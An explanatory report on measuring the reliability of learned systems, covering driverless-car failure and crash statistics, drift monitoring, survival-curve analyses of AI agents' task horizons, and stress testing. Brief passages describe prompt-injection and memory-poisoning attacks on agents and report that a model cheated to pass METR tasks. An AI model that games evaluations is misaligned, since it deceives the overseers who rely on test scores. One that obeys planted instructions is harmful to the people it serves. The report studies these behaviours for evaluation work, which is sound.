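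Suppose a detector fails on one in a million images drawn from its profile. Someone who tests a copy on three million random images has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate which small changes to an image will increase the error, and may need far fewer attempts. After one success, the attacker can present the same image repeatedly, and the detector will fail on it with probability close to 1.

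A more useful quantity is the effort it takes to find a failing input, given what the attacker knows and can change. Even this effort changes over time, because attackers learn from each other and respond to new defences. In a fault tree, an analyst could split the event into "somebody attacks" and "the attack succeeds". Once a successful method becomes public, past attempts don't predict either probability well.

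Attackers can target language-model agents in many ways. Pan and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which attackers planted text in documents that an agent retrieves, or inserted false memories through ordinary questions. They also cite a 2026 classification that sorts such traps into six kinds, including hidden instructions and attacks on the person supervising the agent. The experiments show that the attacks can work, but they cannot provide a failure rate for agents in service, which would require counting real attempts as well as successes.

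### Disengagements in California

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode. The exits usually do not involve a crash. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 of them from four firms between December 2017 and November 2019, using the miles driven as exposure. For each firm, their model is

expected disengagements in month t = miles in month t × exp(α + βt),

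where β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are becoming rarer.

They started from a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at the rate the model gives. The variance of each count then equals its expected value. To check this, they squared the difference between the observed and expected counts for each month, divided it by the expected count, and averaged the results, correcting for the number of fitted parameters. This average, φ, should be about 1. If it is larger, the counts vary more than a Poisson process predicts, and the standard error of β must be multiplied by √φ.

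| Firm | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | -2% | -5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | -7% | -9% to -5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | -14% | -20% to -6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +1% | -4% to +5% |

Waymo's estimated decline was about 1.9 standard errors from zero under the Poisson assumption, which is borderline by the usual statistical standard, and 1.3 after the correction. Cruise and Pony AI still improved clearly. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. That is fair, but the result is also compatible with a large improvement, since the interval runs from a fall of nearly half per year to a rise of about 13%.

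A φ of 2 or 3 is evidence against stable variation, because it means something besides chance and a steady trend was affecting the monthly counts at Waymo and Pony AI. Pan and colleagues suggest clusters of events, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes. Their correction widens the intervals but does not identify the cause, which somebody needs to know to predict next month's rate.

Combining all of a firm's cars also hides differences between them. Min and colleagues (2022), whose work Pan and colleagues summarize, modelled each car's disengagement rate as a function of the date and that car's mileage. They tried several trend curves, including a Weibull, two other standard formulas and a flexible curve that can bend but not reverse direction. They too found improvement at some manufacturers but not all. Their approach keeps information that monthly totals discard, but it needs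 mileage for every car.

Both analyses depend on what makes a test driver take over. A driver who comes to trust the car will intervene less, so the rate will fall even if the car has not improved. Neither analysis counts dangerous behaviour that the driver fails to notice.

### What the crash record can show

Crashes are a better measure of harm than disengagements, and Waymo now has enough of them to study. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles, compared with the roughly 1,020 it would expect from human drivers. Waymo calculates its intervals from a Poisson distribution. If the variance were twice what that distribution implies, as it was for Waymo's disengagements, the interval around the crash rate would be about 1.4 times as wide. That would barely affect the comparison, because the difference is so large.

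The total is weaker evidence about stability because a cumulative figure changes slowly. Waymo combines miles from every software release, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles (the Waymo update), at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. If the injury rate had doubled over the last 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have dropped only to about 79%.

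If Waymo did not revise the earlier data, the published percentages imply a reduction of roughly 80% to 85% for those last 50 million miles. There is therefore no sign of a sudden deterioration, but the period contains only about 34 injury crashes, so chance could shift its rate by a third. The whole record contains only about three serious-injury crashes, too few for the same check. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

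Independent work supports the general finding. Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. They relied on Waymo for the mileage, since no other company publishes enough of it. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

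Another review, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, covered 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. Many of these crashes began with somebody else's driving, so the crash rate depends on other road users as well as on Waymo's software.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two limits of the IIHS study. The study excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, and driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies to the second point that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the comparison with humans,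 but the concern about future monitoring is harder to answer. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, and his researchers had to read every crash narrative by hand.

### Retraining as repair

Pan and colleagues extend reliability-growth models from bug fixes to retraining, new policies and tighter permissions. They treat each change as a repair. The analyst records which version was running at each failure, then compares the failure rates before and after each change.

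Retraining can change any of a model's parameters, whereas replacing a pump's seal doesn't change its bearing. An update that helps a car with school buses could therefore make it worse at something else. Pan and colleagues warn that an update can damage earlier abilities, and that a higher test score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test. They also summarize an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025), who repeatedly retrained an image classifier on attacked images. Accuracy could fall and then recover, which would not fit a model that assumes steady improvement.

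The comparison also assumes a similar mix of inputs before and after the update, and it needs more failures than people might expect. If 20 failures drop to 10 over the same mileage, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With a φ of 2, it is only 1.3. The drop could therefore look like chance even if the correction really halved the failure rate.

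### Declared operating limits

The operator could keep the car out of night rain instead of predicting the error rate there. If this worked perfectly, the detector's error rate would go back to 0.1%, however rainy the city. California's freeway ban is a limit of this kind, imposed on the operator from outside.

The car has to recognize when it is about to cross the limit, which can itself be a difficult perception task. Closed freeway lanes are outside the area where a car should drive, but Waymo's cars entered some of them. Suppose the car in the rainy city avoids 90% of night-rain scenes but fails to recognize the other 10%. Night rain then makes up about 2.4% of the scenes it still drives in, and its error rate is 0.22%, more than twice what the operator intended.

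A limit also has to cover whatever affects the failures. A limit on only weather and road type will not help if the detector fails on a new design of sign. And limits do little against an adversary, who can work within them.

### Drift monitors

A drift monitor is software that checks for changes while a system is in use. It can track inputs, for example by comparing recent images with older ones, or results, such as errors and how often people override the system. Shewhart's control chart is a simple version.

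If reviewers check 1,000 of the detector's scenes each day, they expect about 1.5 errors at an error rate of 0.149%. A limit three standard deviations above that would trigger an alarm at six errors. At the original rate, false alarms would occur about once in 230 days. If the rate rose to 1.08%, the chance of an alarm each day would be about 96%. The chart works well here only because the increase is large and reviewers determine the right answer for 1,000 scenes a day.

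The chart also assumes that scenes are independent, but rain comes in storms. If night rain makes up 1% of scenes over a year, it could make up 20% on one day in twenty and none on the rest. The chart would then raise an alarm on almost every rainy day, even though the yearly rate was stable. The operator therefore has to decide over what period the rate should be stable. Pan and colleagues also warn that dependence between successive observations undermines simple drift tests, and advise choosing a test by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from a late one.

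Monitoring the inputs doesn't require knowing the right answers. A jump in night rain from 1% to 20% would be obvious within a hundred scenes. But an input monitor will also flag harmless changes, such as a new colour of taxi, and it cannot detect that the shop has changed its refund period. An attacker can also try to choose inputs that it won't flag. If one failure could kill somebody, an alarm raised after the error rate has gone up may come too late.

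### Evidence with an expiry date

Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence is valid only for the configuration that produced it, so developers who change a prompt, model, tool or workflow should document the change and retest whatever it affects. This is the most cautious of the replies, and it avoids the mistake of treating an old version's record as evidence of a new version's reliability.

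It assumes that somebody notices every change and knows what it affects. A company that rents a language model may not find out when the provider adjusts it, and developers who cannot read a network's rules have no reliable way to tell which behaviours an update left unchanged. The safe choice is to retest everything, but that can take a long time. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so even the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would take more than a year, with no software changes in that time.

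Waymo avoids this by pooling its releases, which assumes that they are similar enough to share a record. An assessor could also give the old record partial weight, as Zhao and colleagues did by stating how confident they were that a new version is no worse than the last. Neither method can establish that similarity from the old miles. Waymo assesses each new version separately to decide whether to release it, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

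Systems that modify themselves would make the problem worse. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change such a system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests, and having a person approve the important ones. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and keeps one change every night. Each version then has at most one day's record. By the 3/n rule, a day without failures supports only the claim that the version fails on at most about three tasks per 1,000, however many years the agent has been running.

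## What happens when Weibull curves are fitted to AI agents?

A model with fixed parameters does not age, but an agent can fail at any point during a run, so researchers have fitted survival curves to agents' results, treating each run as a lifetime. The first Weibull fits suggested that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have been working. That conclusion depends on tasks of the same length being similar, and they differ a great deal.

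### Human time as the clock

The data come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It gives agents automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it also pays skilled people to do the same work and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than the human time, does not affect this measure.

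To find the horizon, METR fits the curve

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^a),

where S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, T is the 50% horizon and a is the steepness. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. It becomes a survival curve if a success on a 60-minute task counts as surviving 60 minutes of human work.

These are unusual survival data because METR records only whether each run passed or failed at the end. An engineer would have similar data after inspecting each bearing once, at a different age. The ten-minute tasks are also different tasks from the ten-hour ones, as if the engineer had inspected young bearings of one design and old bearings of another.

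### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that a task is a chain of steps, that one failed step ruins the task, and that the risk of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a human. These assumptions make the hazard rate constant, which gives a Weibull curve with k = 1, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data set, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord's rule gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15.

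The constant-hazard model fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but squaring the success rate each time the task length doubles gives 0.4%, so the mismatch is larger than he stated.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and let k vary. The fitted k was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The next month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate because k was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had a larger scale s but about the same k. Read literally, these fits mean that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, and that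 the hazard rate falls even faster for people, perhaps because they catch their own mistakes.

The data do not clearly favour the Weibull formula over METR's log-logistic one. Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better. In a METR (2026) research note, Alexander Barry predicted the results for each family of similar tasks from the results for the others. The Weibull curve and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well. Yet Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic one, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

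The 99% horizon depends strongly on the Weibull shape parameter k. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard rate (k = 1) implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. With k = 0.6, it is about 30 seconds.

A few failures on very short tasks can also change the whole curve. When Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

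### Two kinds of task

A statistically significant k below 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from mixing tasks with different hazard rates, and collecting more data would not remove that effect. For example, if half of all tasks have a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per minute and the other half a constant rate of 0.1, a single Weibull curve fitted to enough of these tasks will have a k below 1, even though no task's hazard rate falls over time.

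| Task length (minutes) | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Success on all tasks | Pooled hazard rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.036 |
| 30 | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.005% | 18% | 0.010 |

The pooled hazard rate starts at 0.055, the average of the two rates, and falls by more than two-thirds in the first 30 minutes, although no task's own hazard rate changes. By 30 minutes, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, so only about 6% of the surviving runs are on them. A Weibull curve drawn through the success rates at 10 and 100 minutes would have a k of about 0.57, close to the value Ord took as evidence of a declining hazard. The same effect occurs in a batch of hardware with some defective units. Unrecorded differences like these, which multiply a unit's hazard rate, are called frailty.

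Ord had described this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It also applies to the human figures, which pool people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, so a k of 0.37 may reflect a wider mix rather than better error correction.

The pooled curve can still be the right one for some forecasts. In the example, an operator who knows nothing about a task's difficulty, but can see that the run has not failed after 30 minutes, should give it an 87% chance of lasting another ten. The chance is that high because the task is probably one of the easier ones, not because working longer has made the agent more reliable. If the operator knows that the task is one of the harder ones, the chance is 37%, the same as at the start.

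METR's data contain clear signs of such a mix. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every one of these tasks had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them.

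*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

It is still unclear how widely tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a model that allows for this variation. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task. METR's figure had been 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated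 task lengths as differences in difficulty.

### What one run per task can establish

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly what such curves reveal. (This is a different author from the Zhao of the driverless-car calculations.) In Zhao's model each task has its own frailty Z, and a run on a task of length t succeeds with probability

p = exp(-Z(t/s)^k).

Here k is the shape parameter within a task. Z can have any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same at every task length.

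Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only lower the apparent shape, so a constant hazard rate can look as if it falls, and a rising one can look constant. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that the underlying shape, k, is at least 0.6. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, k is exactly 0.6, but if difficulty varies enough, a k of 1 or 2 could produce the same curve. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not narrow the range of possible values of k.

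The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve, where k must be at least the steepness a. A steepness above 1 would rule out a constant or falling hazard rate within this model. An analyst can check whether a is above 1 from the published 50% and 80% horizons, because it is only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, both succeed with probability

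p² = exp(-2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(-Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The last expression is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same frailty. This equality still holds after averaging over all tasks. So the analyst plots the success rate against task length, once for a single run and once for two runs both succeeding, and measures the factor between the task lengths at which the two curves reach the same rate. If two runs both succeed at ten minutes as often as one run succeeds at 20, the factor is 2 and k is 1. A factor above 2 means that k is below 1, and a factor below 2 means that k is above 1.

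In the example with two kinds of task, one run succeeds on 64% of ten-minute tasks. Two runs of the same ten-minute task both succeed 48% of the time. This equals the success rate of one run on 20-minute tasks, so the method correctly gives k = 1. If all ten-minute tasks were equally hard, both runs would succeed only 40% of the time.

Zhao also gives three cases that produce exactly the same log-logistic curve, with a steepness of 0.8. At the 50% horizon, they compare as follows.

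| Shape k within each task | Hazard rate during a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 50% | 43% |

These differences are small, so the method needs many tasks. It also needs independent runs. If a server problem spoils several runs of a task at once, their results will agree more often than those of independent runs would, and the estimate of k will be too high. Whether two models fail together is a separate question, because these runs all use the same model.

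### The first steps of a long task

Reading k as the way risk changes during a task requires one more assumption, that the first ten minutes of a ten-hour task are as risky as a whole ten-minute task. METR's data cannot confirm this, because no task appears at two lengths and nobody records when a run went wrong. Zhao proves that if longer tasks have lower success rates, an analyst can always draw a single survival curve through the results, whatever happened in the early steps. In that case, no statistical method that uses only the final outcomes can detect that the assumption is false.

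Researchers can test the assumption by recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, in tasks that start the same way. Zhao built such a task from arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list, adds the next entry in the other, and reports the result. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version, and a program can check every step.

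In the pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more steps followed. It did better with the short version on 65 of the problems and worse on 17. In later experiments with new problems, the gap for the same model was 9.5 to 14 percentage points. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 31.5 points with lengths of 48 and 96 steps.

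Zhao then separated the effect of longer lists from the effect of asking for more results. For Qwen3-8B, doubling the length of the lists while asking for the same 24 results lowered the success rate by 11.5 points. Asking for more results from lists of the same length made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the gap, and asking for more results also mattered. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (pieces of text) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, a very small amount for a language model.

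The same experiments can be used to test whether the hazard rate rises within a run, without comparing tasks of different lengths. If risk does not grow during a 48-step task, the chance of getting all 48 steps right should be at least the chance that two separate runs both get the first 24 right. In the pilot it was about 50 percentage points lower, so on at least some problems risk built up faster in the second half. When Zhao supplied the correct number at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate went back to that of a short task.

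This is strong evidence that the assumption can fail, but weaker evidence about agents in general. Zhao tested two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, without any tools. Zhao wrote down the main analyses before seeing the results, but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry. A ten-hour programming task may well be harder from its first minute than a ten-minute one if long tasks come with longer instructions and more files to read, but this is still an open question.

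### METR's data, analysed again

Zhao applied the two-run method to both of METR's public releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and partly overlap. The analysis covered 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer, and was repeated with many different selections of tasks and runs. The 95% interval for k did not lie entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses, so the data provide no evidence that hazard rates fall during a task. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a decline, not as evidence that there is none.

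For the strongest models, those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, many of the intervals for k lay entirely above 1, which would mean a rising hazard rate. GPT-5, for example, had a k of about 2.2 in the newer data, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8. But the result depends on which data Zhao included.

| Data used | Older release: strong models with k clearly above 1 | Newer release: strong models with k clearly above 1 |
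|---|---|---|
| All tasks and runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row controls for problems that affect runs started together. The third row is more troubling because, when tasks with only estimated lengths are excluded, the newer release no longer shows a clear rise for any strong model.

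All these results assume that runs of the same task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that the log-logistic curve is right, and that METR's decisions to repeat or exclude runs did not depend on the runs' outcomes. Zhao's test for dependence between runs was weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the dependence at most 13% of the time.

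k shows how risk changes during a task only if the assumption about first steps also holds. If it fails, the estimate can be misleading in the opposite direction from the error caused by a mix of tasks. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but a task twice as long has twice the hazard rate per minute. The total risk over a task is the rate times the length, so it grows with the square of the length, and the two-run method gives k = 2, about what Zhao found for many of the strong models. The estimates are therefore equally consistent with errors that build up during a task and with long tasks that are harder throughout.

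An anonymous paper under review in late 2026, which Zhao discusses, independently found shapes above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks. It used the same METR data and also had to assume that difficulty does not change with length. The agreement makes a mistake in Zhao's calculations less likely, but both results still depend on that assumption. An operator who wants to rely on falling risk late in a task would need checkpoint records from real agent runs.

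### An uncertain clock and a disputed failure

The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of exposure to risk. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for the models and compared this with the human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

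The task lengths are imprecise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Random errors in length flatten the success curve, which tends to make k look lower, much as using calendar age does for starter motors.

METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. These people resemble the surviving units in a hardware test, because their attempts show that the task can take longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took these attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress depends much less on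 how task time is measured than any single model's horizon does.

What counts as a failure can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some runs appeared to pass by cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the results:

- Counting these runs as failures gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
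- Leaving them out gave 71 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of the three measurements robust. Leaving out runs in which the model cheated has the same flaw as removing grinding bearings from a test, because a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it cannot solve honestly.

METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its earlier task set had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. The new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons kept growing exponentially on some kinds of work, but models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked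 models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

These additions are valuable for measuring capability, but they make a survival curve harder to interpret. If open-ended tasks are more common among the long ones, the mix of difficulty changes with length, which Zhao's method does not allow. An analyst could fit the two kinds of task separately, as an engineer would for two failure modes, but each curve would then have fewer tasks.

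### Conversations under pressure

Conversation turns are a better measure of time, because an observer can see the turn at which a conversation goes wrong. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from a set of 700. When the first answer was correct, they challenged it up to eight times, for example by claiming that an expert disagreed or by appealing to emotion. They defined a conversation's lifetime as the number of turns until the first wrong answer, and treated conversations with no wrong answer after eight turns as censored.

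Researchers fitted several survival models to 36,951 conversation turns, including Weibull models in which the subject, the difficulty of the question and changes of topic could stretch or shrink the scale s. The best of these models ranked conversations well by how soon they would fail. A warning system based on a Weibull model raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and raised a false alert in 19% of those that did not. For a simpler rule based only on changes of topic, the corresponding rates were 62% and 32%.

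The predicted probabilities are less convincing than the rankings. Li and colleagues scored each probability by its squared difference from the outcome, so lower is better and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The basic Weibull model scored between 0.25 and 0.27 in the third to fifth turns, about as well as always predicting 50%. Another model scored 0.000 in the eighth turn, which is implausible because more than a third of the test conversations for the warning system never failed. The calculation may have treated every conversation as over by then. The low scores in the last turns are therefore poor evidence for Li and colleagues' claim that the Weibull model captures an accelerating risk.

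Li and colleagues also found that abrupt changes between one prompt and the next were associated with earlier failures. The size of this effect varied over the conversation, which violates the assumption of the proportional hazards model. They present their alternative as free of that assumption, but for a Weibull curve with a fixed k, multiplying s by a constant also multiplies the hazard rate by a constant, so the hazards are still proportional.

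Their most surprising result was that conversations with a large total change of topic tended to survive longer. They suggest that models adapt as a conversation develops. A mixed population would also explain the result, because a model may keep an answer it knows well for all eight turns, and only a long conversation has time to accumulate a large total change of topic. They recorded difficulty, but only in four broad bands, from elementary to professional.

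Li and colleagues also count every wrong answer as the same event, whether the model gave in to pressure or misunderstood the question, so each curve mixes several failure modes. Running every conversation several times with the same prompts would help with the other problem by showing which questions a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong under pressure.

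## Can failures too rare to observe be predicted from tests?

By the 3/n rule, a million test demands without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to three in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion demands a day could fail 3,000 times a day. Manufacturers face a similar problem with parts that should last for decades, so they make the parts fail sooner. Another approach is to measure how close the system came to failing on each test and extrapolate from the worst results. Researchers have tried both approaches on learned components.

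### Bringing failures forward with heat

In an accelerated life test, engineers run units at a higher temperature, voltage or load than in normal use and then convert the failure times. If a chemical reaction causes the failures, as when insulation slowly breaks down, they can convert with the Arrhenius equation. It makes the speed of a reaction proportional to exp(-E/(BT)), where T is the absolute temperature, E is the activation energy (the energy that molecules need to react) and B is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10^-5 electronvolts per kelvin. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the speeds in the test and in use:

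A = exp[(E/B) × (1/T_use - 1/T_test)].

Suppose E is 0.7 electronvolts and the part runs at 55°C (328 K) in use and 125°C (398 K) in the test. Then A is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven correspond to 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years. A depends heavily on E, and would be 42 if E were 0.6 and 145 if E were 0.8. Engineers therefore usually test at several temperatures and estimate E from the results.

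For Weibull lifetimes, heat should divide the scale s by A and leave the shape k unchanged. If k changes between 85°C and 125°C, the hotter test has probably introduced another failure mechanism, such as the softening of a plastic housing. The conversion is valid only if the stress speeds up the same mechanism that causes failures in use.

Testing at high stress can also hide the mechanism that causes most failures at lower stress. Suppose one mechanism has an s of 1,000 hours in the oven and an E of 1.0, and another has an s of 10,000 hours and an E of 0.3. Nearly all the failures in the oven come from the first. At 55°C, the first mechanism's s rises to about 500,000 hours, but the second's rises only to about 65,000. An engineer who saw only the oven failures would expect the parts to last about eight times as long as they do.

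### Stress tests for software

Hong and colleagues look for counterparts of these tests in AI. A model doesn't age, so trying to age it is pointless, but testers can give it more demands, harder inputs or a harsher environment.

Results from tests with more frequent demands are the easiest to convert to normal use. A car that drives 200 miles a day instead of 20 collects the same evidence in a tenth of the time, provided that the roads and weather are just as varied. But it still has to drive the same number of miles, so the 3/n rule still applies.

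Harder inputs include noisy images, adversarial changes and, for face recognition, identical twins. A harsher environment is one outside the range of the training data. For agents, Pan and colleagues add corrupted memory, documents that contain traps, and tools that crash or return false values. No equivalent of the Arrhenius equation exists for these stresses. Hong and colleagues call modelling the acceleration factor the key step, but leave it to future work.

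Some stress tests are useful even without an acceleration factor. Pan and colleagues want to use them to measure how performance degrades and whether a system detects, contains and recovers from a fault. If an agent deletes a customer's files when a tool crashes, its developers should fix that however rarely the tool crashes.

Failure rates from simulation also need to be converted into real-world rates, but simulated results have at least been compared with physical tests. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 study that ran the same driving tests in simulation and on a track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. An engineer can use these figures to judge how far to trust the simulator for these scenarios, but not to convert its failure rate into one for public roads.

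### An image classifier under attack

Faddi and colleagues repeatedly attacked and retrained an image classifier, in an experiment that Pan and colleagues call a laboratory accelerated test. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) reports that they modeled the number of failures in each interval using software reliability growth models with covariates, and test accuracy using regression. Of the two best-fitting growth models, one took its hazard function from a discrete form of the Weibull distribution and the other from a truncated logistic distribution.

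Both models describe the classifier during a period of attacks and retraining. To predict its failure rate on ordinary images, an engineer would still need an acceleration factor, which can't be estimated from the failure counts under attack.

One factor probably would not work even for similar classifiers. Adversarial training is meant to reduce failures under attack, but it lowered the detection accuracy of Dong and colleagues' small ground vehicle, so the two failure rates can move in opposite directions.

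### Weighting the hard cases

One conversion requires no theory of why the model fails. If a tester picks input x with probability q(x) instead of its probability P(x) in the operational profile, the failure probability is

p = average over the test inputs of w(x) × P(x)/q(x),

where w(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Take the earlier sign detector, which errs on 5% of scenes in night rain and 0.1% of the rest, with night rain making up 1% of use. A tester who takes half of 10,000 images from night rain should see about 250 errors there and 5 elsewhere. Each rain error counts 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each of the others 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which gives (5 + 9.9)/10,000, or 0.149%, the same as before.

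The weights require a known P(x), the probability of input x in use, and every input that can cause a failure must have some chance of being in the test. Weather records can supply the share of rainy nights, but nobody knows how often a camera will produce a particular adversarial image, so failures on such images have no usable weight.

The calculation is easier for a language model's sampled answers, because software can compute the probability of any given answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how likely it is under the original model relative to the altered one. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which would take tens of thousands of ordinary samples. The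 estimate covers a single prompt, so the risk in service also depends on which prompts people send.

### From difficult prompts to real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, provides the most direct test of converting failure rates under stress to failure rates in use. It compares models' failure rates on difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, with their failure rates in ChatGPT traffic. Dividing one rate by the other gives an acceleration factor for each model.

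| Type of disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 1,200 | 1,300 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Hate | 1,000 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 50 | 210 | 80 | 180 |

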